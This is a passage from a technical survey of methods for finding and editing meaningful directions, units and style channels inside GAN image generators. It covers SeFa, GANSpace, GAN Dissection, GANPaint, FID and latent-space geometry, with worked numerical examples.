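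Shen and Zhou also compared SeFa with InterFaceGAN, a supervised method, on a Progressive GAN trained on faces, using an attribute recogniser to score 2,000 edited images. SeFa's pose direction changed the pose score by 0.51, against 0.53 for InterFaceGAN's. Its gender direction was almost as effective as InterFaceGAN's (0.55 against 0.59), but it raised the age score by 0.46, compared with 0.20 for InterFaceGAN's.

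SeFa found no separate direction for eyeglasses. Its closest match was the gender direction, which raised the eyeglasses score by only 0.09, compared with 0.24 for InterFaceGAN's eyeglasses direction. Shen and Zhou explain that glasses are too small a change to rank highly. GANSpace has the same limitation because it also ranks directions by size. SeFa did find directions for hair colour, hairstyle and brightness. Shen and Zhou had no recogniser for these attributes, so they could not have trained supervised directions for them.

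SeFa had a modest advantage over GANSpace when SeFa's inventors compared the two on StyleGAN faces. Users preferred SeFa's edits in 59% of cases, and its average attribute score was 0.38, compared with 0.33 for GANSpace.

### Directions that a second network can tell apart

A large change in an early layer need not be a clear change in the picture. Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, judged directions by the finished image instead. They trained K directions, d₁ to d_K, together with a recogniser network, while the generator stayed fixed. Each training step works as follows:

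1. Draw a random z, a direction number k and a shift ε between −6 and 6.
2. Generate two images, G(z) and G(z + εd_k).
3. Show both to the recogniser, which guesses k and ε.
4. Adjust the recogniser and the directions to reduce the error, which is the classification loss for k plus 0.25 times the absolute error in ε.

The gradient passes through the generator to the directions, so training adjusts them to produce changes that are easy to tell apart. If two directions both mix age with pose, the recogniser will confuse them, and its error falls as they become more distinct.

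A very long shift can satisfy the training objective but be useless for editing, because it sends every z to nearly the same easily recognised image. Voynov and Babenko prevented this by fixing the length of each direction at 1 and training the recogniser to estimate the shift size ε as well. Without the loss term for ε, some directions turned every picture into the same one.

Eleven people with a background in machine learning evaluated each direction by looking at its effect on ten random images. They counted a direction as interpretable if its effect was consistent and changed a single, easily understood property. The table gives the share of directions that met both criteria.

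| Generator | Random directions | Coordinate axes of z | Trained directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Anime faces | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Celebrity faces (Progressive GAN) | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet (BigGAN) | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

Training the directions helped a great deal on digits and anime faces. On celebrity faces, the trained directions did no better than chance, and on BigGAN they barely beat the coordinate axes. The axes probably do well in BigGAN because each coordinate of z enters at one particular depth, which restricts its effect. However, most of the interpretable axes changed colour or texture, while 45% of the interpretable trained directions changed geometry, such as zoom or rotation.

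Voynov and Babenko also report how often the recogniser identified the direction. The trained directions did best on all four generators, as expected, since training optimised this. But high accuracy is weak evidence that the directions are interpretable. On the anime generator, a recogniser trained on random directions identified 85% of them, although the assessors found none interpretable. A direction that always adds age and glasses together is as recognisable as one that adds only age, provided no other direction does the same.

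The share of interpretable directions also depends on how many are trained. With 15 directions for BigGAN, the task was so easy that training did little to separate them, and 30% were interpretable. With 120, the share was 69%, although larger sets often contained duplicates.

One BigGAN direction turned the background white and left the main object unchanged. Voynov and Babenko used this direction to produce pictures with the object already outlined, then trained a network on them to find the main object in real photographs. The network performed about as well as other methods that relied on the same category labels. This result is the best argument for searching without labels, because the direction was useful and no earlier study had looked for it.

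### A comparison on known factors

Each of these three methods did well in its own paper. Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues (2021) compared them in *Disentangled Representations from Non-Disentangled Models*, using artificial image collections whose underlying factors, such as an object's colour and orientation, are known exactly. They trained StyleGAN2 on each collection, took ten directions from each method, and trained an encoder to estimate an image's position along those directions. They then scored how well the ten numbers separated the factors.

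Their main score is the mutual information gap. For each factor, this is the difference between the information carried by the most informative number and by the second most informative, scaled so that the maximum is 1. A factor scores 1 if one number captures it fully and the others contain nothing about it, and 0 if the top two numbers are equally informative. The table gives averages over all factors.

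| Method | Cars3D | 3D Shapes | MPI3D | Isaac3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANSpace | 0.143 | 0.188 | 0.160 | 0.190 |
| SeFa | 0.137 | 0.216 | 0.198 | 0.448 |
| Khrulkov and colleagues' own method | 0.098 | 0.398 | 0.155 | 0.352 |
| Voynov and Babenko | 0.107 | 0.160 | 0.073 | 0.140 |

The fourth method extends SeFa to deeper layers by finding the small changes to w that alter a given layer most. On Cars3D, the differences between methods are no larger than the variation between training runs. SeFa's lead over GANSpace on Isaac3D is much larger, but it comes from a single trained generator.

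Voynov and Babenko's directions scored below those of GANSpace and SeFa on every collection. Khrulkov and colleagues suggest that this is partly because only ten directions were allowed. PCA and SeFa rank their directions, so one can keep the top ten, but the trained directions have no ranking. Judging by Voynov and Babenko's own results, ten also seems too few for their method to work well.

None of these scores is close to 1, but they are about as good as those of models trained specifically to separate factors. On Isaac3D, SeFa scored 0.448, while two StyleGANs with an extra training term for this purpose scored 0.328 (the large one) and 0.404 (the small one). Khrulkov and colleagues concluded that StyleGAN's latent space is largely disentangled even without such a term.

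### A vocabulary from free descriptions

In the 2020 methods, a few researchers looked at the directions and named them. Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021) turned naming into an experiment in *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space*, using a BigGAN trained on photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

First they needed directions that change something specific. They started with a random direction of length 1 and adjusted it to change the activations of one chosen layer as little as possible. They repeated this for different layers, keeping the directions for different layers perpendicular. SeFa does nearly the opposite, looking for the largest change. They made 20 directions for each of 64 random z vectors and applied each one to a cottage, a kitchen, a lake and a medina (an outdoor market). Online workers saw each image before and after the edit and described the difference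 in their own words.

The 5,120 descriptions contained 2,800 distinct concepts. Most mentioned several changes at once, such as snow, a blue sky and eerie clouds. To get one direction per word, Schwettmann and colleagues assumed that a direction is roughly the sum of the directions for the words in its description. If D holds the directions, one per row, and W records which words each description contains, the word directions E are those that minimise

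‖WE − D‖² + λ‖E‖²

where the second term keeps them from growing too long. Suppose that workers described one direction as "snow, blue" and another as just "snow". Ignoring the second term, the second direction is the snow vector, and subtracting it from the first gives the blue vector. With thousands of descriptions, the regression does this for all words at once. It can therefore separate two words that often occur together, as long as some descriptions contain one without the other. A simple difference of means can't do this without balancing.

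The resulting directions had to pass a recognition test. Workers saw an original image and four edited versions and picked the edit that showed a given concept, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Test | Correct |
|---|---|
| New z, same kind of scene | 66% |
| Different kind of scene | 39% |
| Two concepts combined | 44% |

Within one kind of scene, people recognised all but about 6% of the concepts more often than chance. Transfer between scenes was much weaker. People recognised the concept 39% of the time, although Schwettmann and colleagues describe this as most of the time. Transfer worked best for concepts that workers had mentioned in both scenes, but even some of those failed, which suggests that BigGAN partly ties a concept's direction to the kind of scene. There were exceptions, such as snow in a medina, even though the training photographs of medinas contained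 no snow.

For the combinations, they averaged two word directions. This test was harder because two of the wrong answers each contained one of the two concepts, and people who chose wrongly tended to pick one of those. Combinations worked about equally well whether or not the two words had appeared in the same description. For example, "purple" and "people" had never appeared together, but averaging their directions produced an image of a purple market full of people.

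The group also collected descriptions of random and GANSpace directions. People used 3,156 distinct words to describe the group's own directions, 2,975 for GANSpace's and 2,316 for random ones. On a measure of how closely the descriptions agreed in meaning, the scores were 0.393, 0.343 and 0.375 in the same order, so people agreed slightly less about GANSpace's directions than about random ones. The comparison is a little unfair to GANSpace, because the test used hundreds of its components, not just the leading ones, and didn't restrict each to the layers where it works best.

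### Do unlabelled directions have to mean anything?

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that images alone cannot determine which factors produced them. Suppose that two independent, normally distributed numbers produce a face, z₁ for the smile and z₂ for age. Now define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

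These are also independent and normally distributed. A generator that takes u as its input and first converts it back to z produces exactly the same range of faces, but each of its inputs changes both the smile and the age. No method that uses only the faces can determine which of the two generators made them, or whether "smile" and "age" are the real factors or two mixtures of them. The theorem extends this to two or more independent factors and to distributions that a rotation would alter.

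The group also trained more than 12,000 models using six methods meant to separate factors. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the good models seemed impossible to identify without labels.

The theorem covers methods that use only images, whereas the 2020 methods also use a particular trained generator. In the example above, rotating the inputs from z to u also rotates the weight matrix A. SeFa's eigenvectors rotate with it, so they produce the same edits as before. SeFa's results therefore depend on how the generator responds to its input, not on the arbitrary choice of axes.

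This doesn't refute the theorem, since a generator could still scramble smile and age in a more complicated, curved way. Whether trained generators do so is an empirical question. Locatello and colleagues themselves allowed that real models may have a structure that a suitable method can exploit, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that training may naturally lead some models to the separated solution. The recognition tests and the scores on known factors suggest that GANs often come fairly close to it. The second finding still applies in full. The computation doesn't show which directions are good, so people have to look at them or check them with labels.

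### Which method to use

Supervised methods are better for properties that people can name and label, especially those that change only a small part of the image. An eyeglasses direction, for example, is unlikely to be near the top of a ranking by size.

SeFa and GANSpace are natural starting points for surveying what an unfamiliar generator can do. Both are fast and rank their directions, so one can look at only the first 20. SeFa is more convenient for generators with a linear first layer, where sampling adds nothing. GANSpace also shows how w is distributed, and its leading components produce much cleaner edits when applied to only a few layers.

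Voynov and Babenko's method takes longer and leaves a hundred or more unranked directions to inspect. It makes sense when the rankings may miss the interesting change, or when the useful directions may not be perpendicular, as PCA and SeFa require. Schön, Selvan and Petersen (2022), in *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods*, chose it for the second reason. They worked with chest scans of 1,010 patients, which radiologists would have had to spend time labelling. They found the same eight directions in both a GAN and a VAE, including body width, rotation and the height of the slice in the body, although the models were trained only on two-dimensional slices. They also found the inspection slow and had no good measure for deciding when to stop training. The team member who named the directions had no medical training, so an expert might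 have found more.

The vocabulary method lets people ask for an edit in words, but it needs thousands of descriptions. As a less demanding compromise, Härkönen and colleagues suggest using their components to narrow the space in which a supervised method searches. With 100 components instead of 512 dimensions, a classifier needs fewer labelled examples, but it can't find a property that depends mainly on the 412 components left out.

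## Switching units off and on inside the generator

Moving a latent code along a direction usually changes all of its numbers a little, and the effect can reach the whole image. A more selective method is to set a few channels in a hidden layer to zero, or to a high value, while the generator runs. This can make one kind of object disappear or appear, sometimes in a chosen place, and helps show which parts of the network produce that object.

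### Bedrooms without windows

Radford and colleagues tried switching off units in 2015, in a DCGAN that generated bedrooms. They drew 52 boxes by hand around windows in 150 generated pictures. They then fitted a logistic regression, a linear classifier that gives each feature map a weight, to activations in the second-highest convolutional layer. It was trained to tell activations inside the boxes from activations at random places in the same pictures. A positive weight means that a high value in that map counts as evidence of a window. They dropped all 200 maps with positive weights at every position. In new random bedrooms, the windows mostly disappeared and other objects took their place.

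The evidence is a set of before-and-after pictures. Radford and colleagues did not count the windows or try dropping 200 other maps for comparison. They also dropped every map with a positive weight, however small, so many of the 200 maps may have had little to do with windows.

### Matching units to objects

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues turned this kind of experiment into a method with measurements, using Progressive GANs trained on rooms and churches. Most of their edits are in the fourth layer, which has 512 units, each with a map of 8×8 values. They first looked for units that are active where a given object appears in the finished picture:

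1. Generate an image and enlarge the unit's map to the size of the image.
2. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map exceeds a threshold.
3. Run a segmentation network, which labels each pixel with the object it belongs to, and mark every pixel labelled "tree".
4. Divide the number of pixels that have both marks by the number that have at least one.

The result is the intersection over union, or IoU. For example, if an image has 30 tree pixels and the unit's map exceeds the threshold at 25 pixels, 20 of which are tree, then 35 pixels are tree, above the threshold, or both. The IoU is 20/35, or 0.57. Bau and colleagues averaged both counts over many images before dividing. If a second image has no trees but the unit is active at 5 pixels, the combined IoU falls to 20/40, or 0.5.

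The threshold differs for each unit and object. Bau and colleagues used a separate set of images to choose the threshold at which the area marked by the unit was most informative about the area covered by the object. Their segmentation network recognises 336 kinds of object, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. They also treated the top, bottom, left and right halves of each object as separate parts.

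One unit in the dining-room generator had an IoU of 0.34 with tables, although the tables differed in colour, material, shape and viewpoint. The unit's map is too coarse to follow a table's outline, which must account for some of the mismatch. To count as a match, a unit had to have an IoU above 0.05 and classify more than 75% of pixels correctly. Both tests were needed because a unit that is always active has an IoU of 0.3 with anything that covers 30% of the picture, and a unit that is never active classifies 99% of pixels correctly for an object that covers 1%.

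Several units usually match the same object. In the living-room generator, 65 of the 512 units in the fourth layer matched sofas. The objects that units matched also depended on the training photographs. The kitchen generator had units for stoves and for the legs of tall stools, while the conference-room generator had separate units for people's heads and bodies. The number of matching units rose during training and was higher in versions of Progressive GAN that made more realistic images.

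To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed online workers the images that most activated each of the 512 living-room units and asked them to describe the highlighted areas in a word or two. For 201 units, at least half of the workers' labels agreed. The segmentation method had a confident label for 154 of these, and other workers judged 149 of those labels accurate. Some of the five failures occurred because the workers' labels and the method's labels were based on different images. Workers called one unit "sofa" because they saw only its top 20 images, but over 1,000 images it was active mostly on ceilings.

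### Why a matching unit may not be a cause

A high IoU shows that a unit is active where an object appears, but the unit may not help draw the object. Suppose that three units, a, b and c, all equal 1 where there is a tree and 0 elsewhere, so each has an IoU of 1 with trees. The next layer draws a tree wherever a + b exceeds 0.5 and gives c a weight of zero. Setting c to zero therefore has no effect. Setting only a to zero has no effect either, because b alone still exceeds 0.5. Removing the tree requires setting both a and b to zero.

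Unit c matches trees because the same earlier layers drive both it and the units that matter. A unit can also match an object because it draws something that goes with it, such as the shade under a tree. Unit a presents a different problem, since it does help to draw trees but a test of single units would miss it. (In transformers, too, later layers can make up for an ablated part.)

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, a later study by much of the same group, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found possible redundancy in a generator of kitchen images. One unit matched parts of windows so well that its highest activation alone predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether the picture would have a large window. But the generator also produced large windows when this unit was inactive, so other units can probably produce them too.

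### Choosing a set of units by its effect

To find causes, Bau and colleagues changed the activations and measured what happened to the picture. Let U be a set of units and P a set of positions in their maps. Ablation sets the activations of U at P to zero. Insertion sets them to k, a list of constants with one value per unit, each being that unit's average activation where the object is present. All other activations keep their values, and the remaining layers f then draw two images:

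x_a = f(0, all other activations)

x_i = f(k, all other activations)

The average causal effect, or ACE, is the difference in how much of the object the two images contain:

ACE = E[s(x_i)] − E[s(x_a)]

Here s(x) is the segmentation network's measure of the object's presence at the chosen positions, and the averages are over random z and positions. Bau and colleagues divided the result by the object's usual share of the picture to make rare and common objects comparable. For example, if trees normally cover 20% of the area, but 26% after insertion and 8% after ablation, the ACE is 0.18, or 0.9 after this division. A high value can come mainly from insertion or mainly from ablation, so it helps to look at the two separately.

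One can't simply try every set. There are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units out of 512. Bau and colleagues therefore gave each unit u a number α_u between 0 and 1, which says how far to change it, and replaced the two edits with partial ones:

partial ablation: (1 − α_u)r_u

partial insertion: α_u k_u + (1 − α_u)r_u

If a unit's activation is 2 and its k is 10, then α = 0.25 gives 1.5 for the ablation and 4 for the insertion. Since α can change gradually, gradient descent can adjust all 512 values at once. It minimises

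−ACE(α) + λ‖α‖

where the second term, with λ setting its weight, keeps the total amount of intervention small. The search starts from the IoU scores, scaled so that the best-matching unit has α = 1. At each step it tries random images and positions, half of them places where the object is present and half places where it is absent but would appear if all the units were set to k. Without this second condition, a search for door units would spend most of its time on sky and grass. At the end, Bau and colleagues kept the 20 units with the largest α.

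Sets of units chosen this way removed more of the trees than sets of the same size chosen by IoU. But ranking by IoU already works fairly well. In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues switched off the 20 units that best matched trees in a church generator, and the area of trees in 10,000 images fell by 53.3%.

### What disappeared and what did not

In conference rooms, switching off 20 of the 512 units removed most of the people, and switching off other sets of 20 removed most of the curtains and windows. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were harder to remove from other kinds of room. In bedrooms they were as hard to remove as tables and chairs were in conference rooms, and in some scenes the generator replaced them with similar-looking things such as paintings.

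Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is easy to remove if the generator has learned that it is optional. Nearly every conference room has chairs, and building codes require windows in bedrooms. This explanation fits the results, but nobody tested it directly, for example by training a generator on a set of bedrooms where half have no window. A simpler explanation is that the generator uses more units to draw common objects. If it uses 60 units to draw chairs, switching off 20 will leave much of each chair in the image.

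Removing trees from images of churches also exposed walls and windows that the trees had covered. Bau and colleagues take this as a sign that the generator computes more of the building than the final picture shows. They may be right, but the layers after the edit could also have filled the gap by extending the wall on either side. Distinguishing the two explanations would require detecting the hidden wall in the activations before removing the tree.

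How important a unit appears also depends on the measure. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier finding that removing units selective for one class hurt an image classifier's overall accuracy no more than removing other units. The 2020 study shows how overall accuracy can hide a large effect. Removing the 20 units, out of 512, that were most important for recognising ski resorts lowered a classifier's accuracy over 365 kinds of scene only from 53.3% to 52.6%. But its accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

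### Repairing bad pictures

Switching units off can also remove faults from images. For each fourth-layer unit, Bau and colleagues looked at the ten images, out of 1,000, that activated it most, and flagged the unit if those images had obvious distortions. Finding 20 such units took about ten minutes. Switching them off largely removed the distortions and left the rest of the picture unchanged.

To measure the improvement, they used the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced to compare a set of generated images with a set of real ones. Each image goes through Inception, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and a late hidden layer gives a vector of visual features. One then computes the mean m and the covariance matrix C of these vectors for the generated images, and m_w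 and C_w for the real ones. The distance is

FID = ‖m − m_w‖² + Tr(C + C_w − 2(C C_w)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This is the squared distance between two normal distributions with those means and covariances. With a single feature it reduces to

(m − m_w)² + (σ − σ_w)²

where σ and σ_w are the standard deviations. Suppose that the feature has mean 5 and standard deviation 2 in real photographs. A generator with mean 4 and standard deviation 1 scores 1 + 1 = 2. A collapsed generator that always draws the same average picture has the right mean but no spread, and scores 0 + 4 = 4. Lower is better, and the score is zero if the means and covariances are equal.

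Heusel and colleagues tested FID by damaging face photographs with noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls, and by mixing in ImageNet pictures. FID rose steadily with the amount of damage, whereas the Inception Score, an older measure that doesn't use real images, sometimes stayed flat or moved the wrong way. Still, FID compares only the means and covariances of features that are useful for classifying ImageNet. It also describes a whole set of images, so it can't show whether an edit had the intended effect on any one of them.

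| | FID | Preferred to the original image |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 43.16 | |
| 20 artifact units off | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units off | 43.17 | 49.9% |

The control with random units shows that switching off just any 20 units does not help. Bau and colleagues measured these FIDs on 10,000 images that strongly activated the artifact units, where the repair had the most to fix, so the figures don't show how much it improves the generator's output as a whole. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a short record of a talk about the same work, gives different FIDs of 52.87 before the repair and 32.11 after it, with 79.0% of people preferring the result. It doesn't explain the difference, but the relative improvement is similar, at 39% compared with 37%.

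Bau and colleagues also searched for artifact units automatically. They generated 200,000 images and, for each unit, computed the FID of the 10,000 images that activated it most. Of the 20 units with the worst scores, ten were among the 20 that people had flagged.

### Doors that appear only on buildings

Insertion was more selective than ablation. Bau and colleagues took 20 door units in a church generator and, at a single position of the 8×8 map, set them to their typical values for doors. This usually produced a door when the position was on a building, and the door's size, angle, material and style suited the wall. It worked especially well where there was already a window, but produced no door in the sky or on a tree.

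To find out where the edit was lost, Bau and colleagues measured how much it changed the activations in every later layer, relative to each channel's usual size. The change grew from layer to layer, peaking at the twelfth, and it grew much more at positions on buildings than near trees or sky. They conclude that later layers can suppress a door that doesn't fit its surroundings.

"Veto" suggests that the later layers cancel the door, but the measurements would look much the same if drawing a door required both active door units and a wall around them. The edit in the sky would then fail because the wall is missing. Bau and colleagues left open how the later layers suppress the signal. Under either explanation, the test shows that a unit's effect depends on the other activations around it. A unit that does nothing in one place may affect the image in another, and averaging its effect over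 all positions will make it look weak.

This also limits what the generator can draw on command. Someone who wants an ordinary church door benefits, since the generator handles the details, but this method can't put a door in the sky. (The same group later obtained edits that break such rules by changing the weights.)

### What the method cannot see

Bau and colleagues can find only concepts that the segmentation network can label. Of the 201 living-room units that people described consistently, 47 had no confident label. One was active on white bars at the top and bottom of the picture, which the network has no category for. The average causal effect has the same limitation, since it uses the same network to measure what changed.

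The segmentation network can also mislabel distorted images. It did this with images from an older type of GAN trained on bedrooms, so some of the GAN's units appeared to represent sky, ground and buildings. Excluding units whose most strongly activating images had an FID of 55 or more removed these labels.

The search also assumes that a fairly small set of units controls the concept. Suppose that t is the amount of tree at some position and b the amount of brick, and that the generator stores them in two units as

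unit 1 = t + b

unit 2 = t − b

With t = 1 and b = 1, the units are 2 and 0. Switching off unit 1 gives 0 and 0, which removes the bricks along with the tree. Switching off unit 2 has no effect, since it is already zero. No combination of units can be switched off to remove only the tree. Subtracting the vector (1, 1) does remove only the tree, because it leaves 1 and −1, which means t = 0 and b = 1. So a layer may contain a usable tree direction even if a search for tree units fails. Something like this must happen in the first layer, where almost no unit matches an object although the activations determine the whole picture.

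### Painting on photographs

Bau, Strobelt and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Photo Manipulation with a Generative Image Prior*, built these edits into GANPaint, a program in which users brush objects such as domes, doors or trees onto a photograph. The program first searches for activations r in the fourth layer from which the generator redraws the photograph. It then applies

r′ = (1 − m)r + m(s·p)

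where m is 1 for the chosen units under the brush and 0 elsewhere, p holds the object's average activations and s is the strength. With s = 0, this is ablation and erases the object. A positive s inserts it. Taking p from another picture makes the new object resemble the one in that picture.

The search works almost perfectly on images the generator made, but poorly on many real photographs. The church generator, for instance, leaves out people and cars because it can't draw them. GANPaint therefore keeps the early layers, which determine the objects, and adjusts the later ones to the photograph. A small extra network learns a multiplier close to 1 for every activation in those later layers, so that the edited image matches the photograph everywhere outside the brush strokes. This takes just under 30 seconds per edit.

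Bau and colleagues showed 206 online workers pairs of results for 20 edited photographs and asked which looked more realistic. The unadjusted generator's pictures won 37.4% of comparisons with the adjusted ones. Pictures made by blending the edited region into the photograph with the best conventional method won 47.2%, so the adjustment had only a small advantage over ordinary blending. In one published failure, a user tried to remove all the chairs from a room, but fragments resembling chair legs remained. Chairs were also hard to remove in the conference-room experiment.

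### Single style channels

StyleGAN2 can also be controlled by individually changing the scales it computes from w for each channel in each layer. Wu and colleagues found that many of these scales, called style channels, each change one small thing in one part of the picture. Of the 9,088 style channels in the face generator, 6,048 scale feature maps. The other 3,040 affect only how each layer converts its maps to colours, and none of them had a local effect.

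To find the local ones, Wu and colleagues started from the effect instead of a match:

1. Generate an image and compute, for each style channel, how strongly a small change in it would alter each pixel. This is the channel's gradient map, which they computed at 32×32 positions.
2. Use a segmentation network to divide the image into regions such as hair, mouth and clothes.
3. For each region, keep the strongest part of the gradient map, choosing the threshold so that this part has the same area as the region.
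4. Count the positions that lie in both and divide by the square of the region's area. The region with the highest score is the channel's region for this image.
5. Repeat this for 1,000 images. The channel counts as local if the same region wins in most of them and the runner-up wins at most half as often.

Dividing by the squared area favours small regions. If half of a 100-position region overlaps with the gradient map, the score is 50/100² = 0.005, whereas half of a 10-position region gives 5/10² = 0.05. A close match with something as small as an ear is better evidence of a local effect than a match with the background.

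A gradient measures how a small change to the channel would alter the picture, whereas an IoU measures only how much a unit's activation overlaps with an object. The procedure is therefore causal from the start, but Wu and colleagues still had to make larger changes to see what each channel did, because a gradient describes only very small ones.

In the face generator, 1,871 channels were local, or 31% of the channels that scale feature maps. The share was 15% for cars and 8% for bedrooms. Most local channels were in the middle layers. Different channels for the ear controlled whether it was visible, what shape it was and whether it had an earring. Wu and colleagues examined the ten most local channels for each region of the face and judged between four and ten of them meaningful, depending on the region.

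#### Finding a channel for a named attribute

A second procedure starts from images that share an attribute. For each channel, it expresses the value in each example as a distance from the generator's average, in standard deviations, and then computes

θ = |mean of these distances| / their standard deviation

If grey-haired faces average 2 standard deviations above normal in some channel, θ is 4 when their spread is 0.5 and 1 when it is 2. This method resembles the mean difference, but it keeps only the most consistent channel instead of the whole vector. It also needs no examples without the attribute, which helps with attributes like blond hair, where the negatives would have to include every other hair colour.

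Wu and colleagues tested 26 facial attributes with 1,000 examples each and inspected the 30 highest-ranked channels by hand. For 16 attributes, at least one channel controlled the attribute on its own, and for 14 of those, the top-ranked channel did. The other highly ranked channels often controlled correlated properties, such as glasses or wrinkles in the case of grey hair, so inspection is still necessary. When they searched only the channels local to the relevant region, 20 examples of sideburns, smiles or grey hair were enough to place a correct channel among the top five more than 92% of the time.

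The search found no single channel that cleanly controlled any of the other ten attributes, which include youth, chubbiness and high cheekbones. Wrinkles, grey hair and glasses have separate channels, so making someone look older means changing several of them. For two of the ten, arched eyebrows and bushy eyebrows, the search missed channels that the first procedure had already found.

#### Are the channels better separated than directions?

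Style channels scored higher than the coordinates of z and w on both disentanglement and completeness. Completeness measures whether a single coordinate captures each attribute, and style channels scored 0.87 on it, compared with 0.57 for w and 0.21 for z. Both w and the style channels contained almost all the information about the attributes (0.97 and 0.99), so the difference is in how they arrange it. In a separate test on other images, the style channels had a smaller lead on disentanglement, scoring 0.63 compared with 0.54 for setting w independently for each layer.

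These scores compare coordinates, but people who edit w normally use directions, so Wu and colleagues also compared their channels with directions from GANSpace and InterFaceGAN. They adjusted the strength of each edit until it changed a classifier's score for the target attribute by the same amount, then measured how much the scores for the other attributes changed. The average of these changes, which they call attribute dependency, was lowest for the single channels at every strength tested. The comparison covers only gender, grey hair and lipstick, which all three methods could control. It leaves out attributes such as age, for which no single channel exists.

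The large number of style channels makes real photographs harder to edit. Searching for style values that reproduce a photograph gives a closer copy than searching for a w. But edits to that copy look less natural, probably because the search can choose combinations of styles that no w would produce. Wu and colleagues got better results by training an encoder to make a first guess and then running only 50 steps of search.

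### Units, style channels and directions

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a unit as any single number that a network computes from its input. This definition covers a channel, a position along a direction, and a feature of a sparse autoencoder (a network trained to split activations into separate components). A channel is a direction with one non-zero coordinate, but according to Zhou and colleagues, earlier work on classifiers found that single channels match meaningful concepts more closely than random directions in the same layer do.

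| | Hidden units | Style channels | Latent directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual edit | Set to zero or a fixed value | Raise or lower one scale | Add a vector |
| Place in the image | Can be chosen | Fixed by the channel | Cannot be chosen |
| Needed to find them | Segmentation network | Segmentation network or 10–30 examples | Labelled examples, or inspection of candidates |
| Typical difficulty | Objects that use many units | Attributes with several parts, such as age | Correlated attributes |

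Hidden units are the obvious choice for adding or removing an object at a particular place. Style channels are better for changing one small attribute, provided the generator is a StyleGAN2. Broad properties such as age or pose need a direction, which can combine many channels in the right proportions. Wu and colleagues suggest looking for directions that combine several style channels. They didn't compare their channels with edits to hidden units, so no measurement shows which causes fewer side effects.

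The edits also differ in how they treat the existing value. Adding αd to an activation shifts it by the same amount in every image. Ablation removes whatever is there, so it makes a large change where the unit is active and none where it is already zero. One can ablate a direction in the same way. If d has length 1, then

r′ = r − (r·d)d

removes the part of r that lies along d and leaves the rest unchanged. When d has a single non-zero coordinate, this is the same as switching off one unit. Insertion also overrides the old value, and its result depends less on the starting image than an addition does. If a unit's value is 1 in one picture and 6 in another, adding 5 gives 6 and 11, while setting the unit to 8 gives 8 in both.

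## Choosing the strength of an edit and checking the result

When an edit adds αd to a latent code, a value of α that is too small has no visible effect. If α is too large, the picture either stops changing as α grows or becomes distorted. The usable range depends on which codes the generator received in training, how varied the training photographs were, and which layers are edited.

### Why a large edit breaks the image

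During training, each coordinate of z is usually an independent random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The squared length of a z with 100 coordinates is a sum of 100 squares that average 1 each, so the length is close to √100 = 10. Large and small coordinates mostly offset each other, so the standard deviation of the length is only about 0.7. Nearly all random codes therefore lie in a thin shell around the origin.

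A straight line between two of these codes leaves the shell, as White pointed out in 2016. Two random codes in 100 dimensions are almost at right angles, so the length of their midpoint is

½ √(10² + 10²) ≈ 7.1

The code at the middle of the straight path is more than four standard deviations shorter than average. Fewer than one random code in 100,000 is that short, so the generator had almost no training on such inputs. In White's examples from a DCGAN, the pictures from the middle of the path were visibly worse than those from the ends.

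He replaced the straight line with an arc, using a formula from computer animation called spherical linear interpolation, or slerp. For codes q₁ and q₂ with an angle θ between them, and t running from 0 to 1,

slerp(t) = [sin((1 − t)θ) / sin θ] q₁ + [sin(tθ) / sin θ] q₂

At the midpoint of two codes at right angles, t = ½ and θ = 90°, so both weights are sin 45° = 0.707. The result is 0.707(q₁ + q₂). The sum q₁ + q₂ has length 14.1, and 0.707 × 14.1 = 10. The same holds all along the path. If both codes have length 10, the squared length of the result is

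100 × [sin²A + sin²B + 2 sin A sin B cos(A + B)] / sin²(A + B)

with A = (1 − t)θ and B = tθ. The expression in the square brackets equals sin²(A + B), so the length is always 10.

Adding an attribute direction d pushes the code z past the outer edge of the shell. If d has length 1 and is at right angles to z, an edit of strength α gives a code of length √(100 + α²). A strength of 5 gives a length of 11.2, which is unusual but not extreme. A strength of 10 gives 14.1, almost six standard deviations above the typical length.

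Shrinking the edited code back to length 10 corrects only its length. With α = 10, this multiplies every coordinate by 0.707. The original code's contribution shrinks by 29%, which can weaken other features of the picture. The coordinate along d is still 7.1, while in a random code it is between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time.

Length is even less useful for detecting an excessive edit in larger spaces. A code with 512 coordinates has a length of about 22.6, and adding 5 along d raises it to about 23.2, less than one standard deviation above normal. Yet a coordinate above 5 comes up only about once in 3.5 million draws. Measuring how far the edit goes along d is a better check. This also works for StyleGAN's w, which has no fixed distribution and so no standard length. One can sample a few thousand w vectors, measure how much they vary along d, and express α in those units.

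For some edits, it is possible to calculate how far the change can go before the image degrades. *GAN "Steerability" without optimization* (Spingarn Eliezer, Banner and Michaeli, 2020) derives paths for shifting and zooming, along with a natural end-point, directly from a generator's weights.

### The same geometry in newer image models

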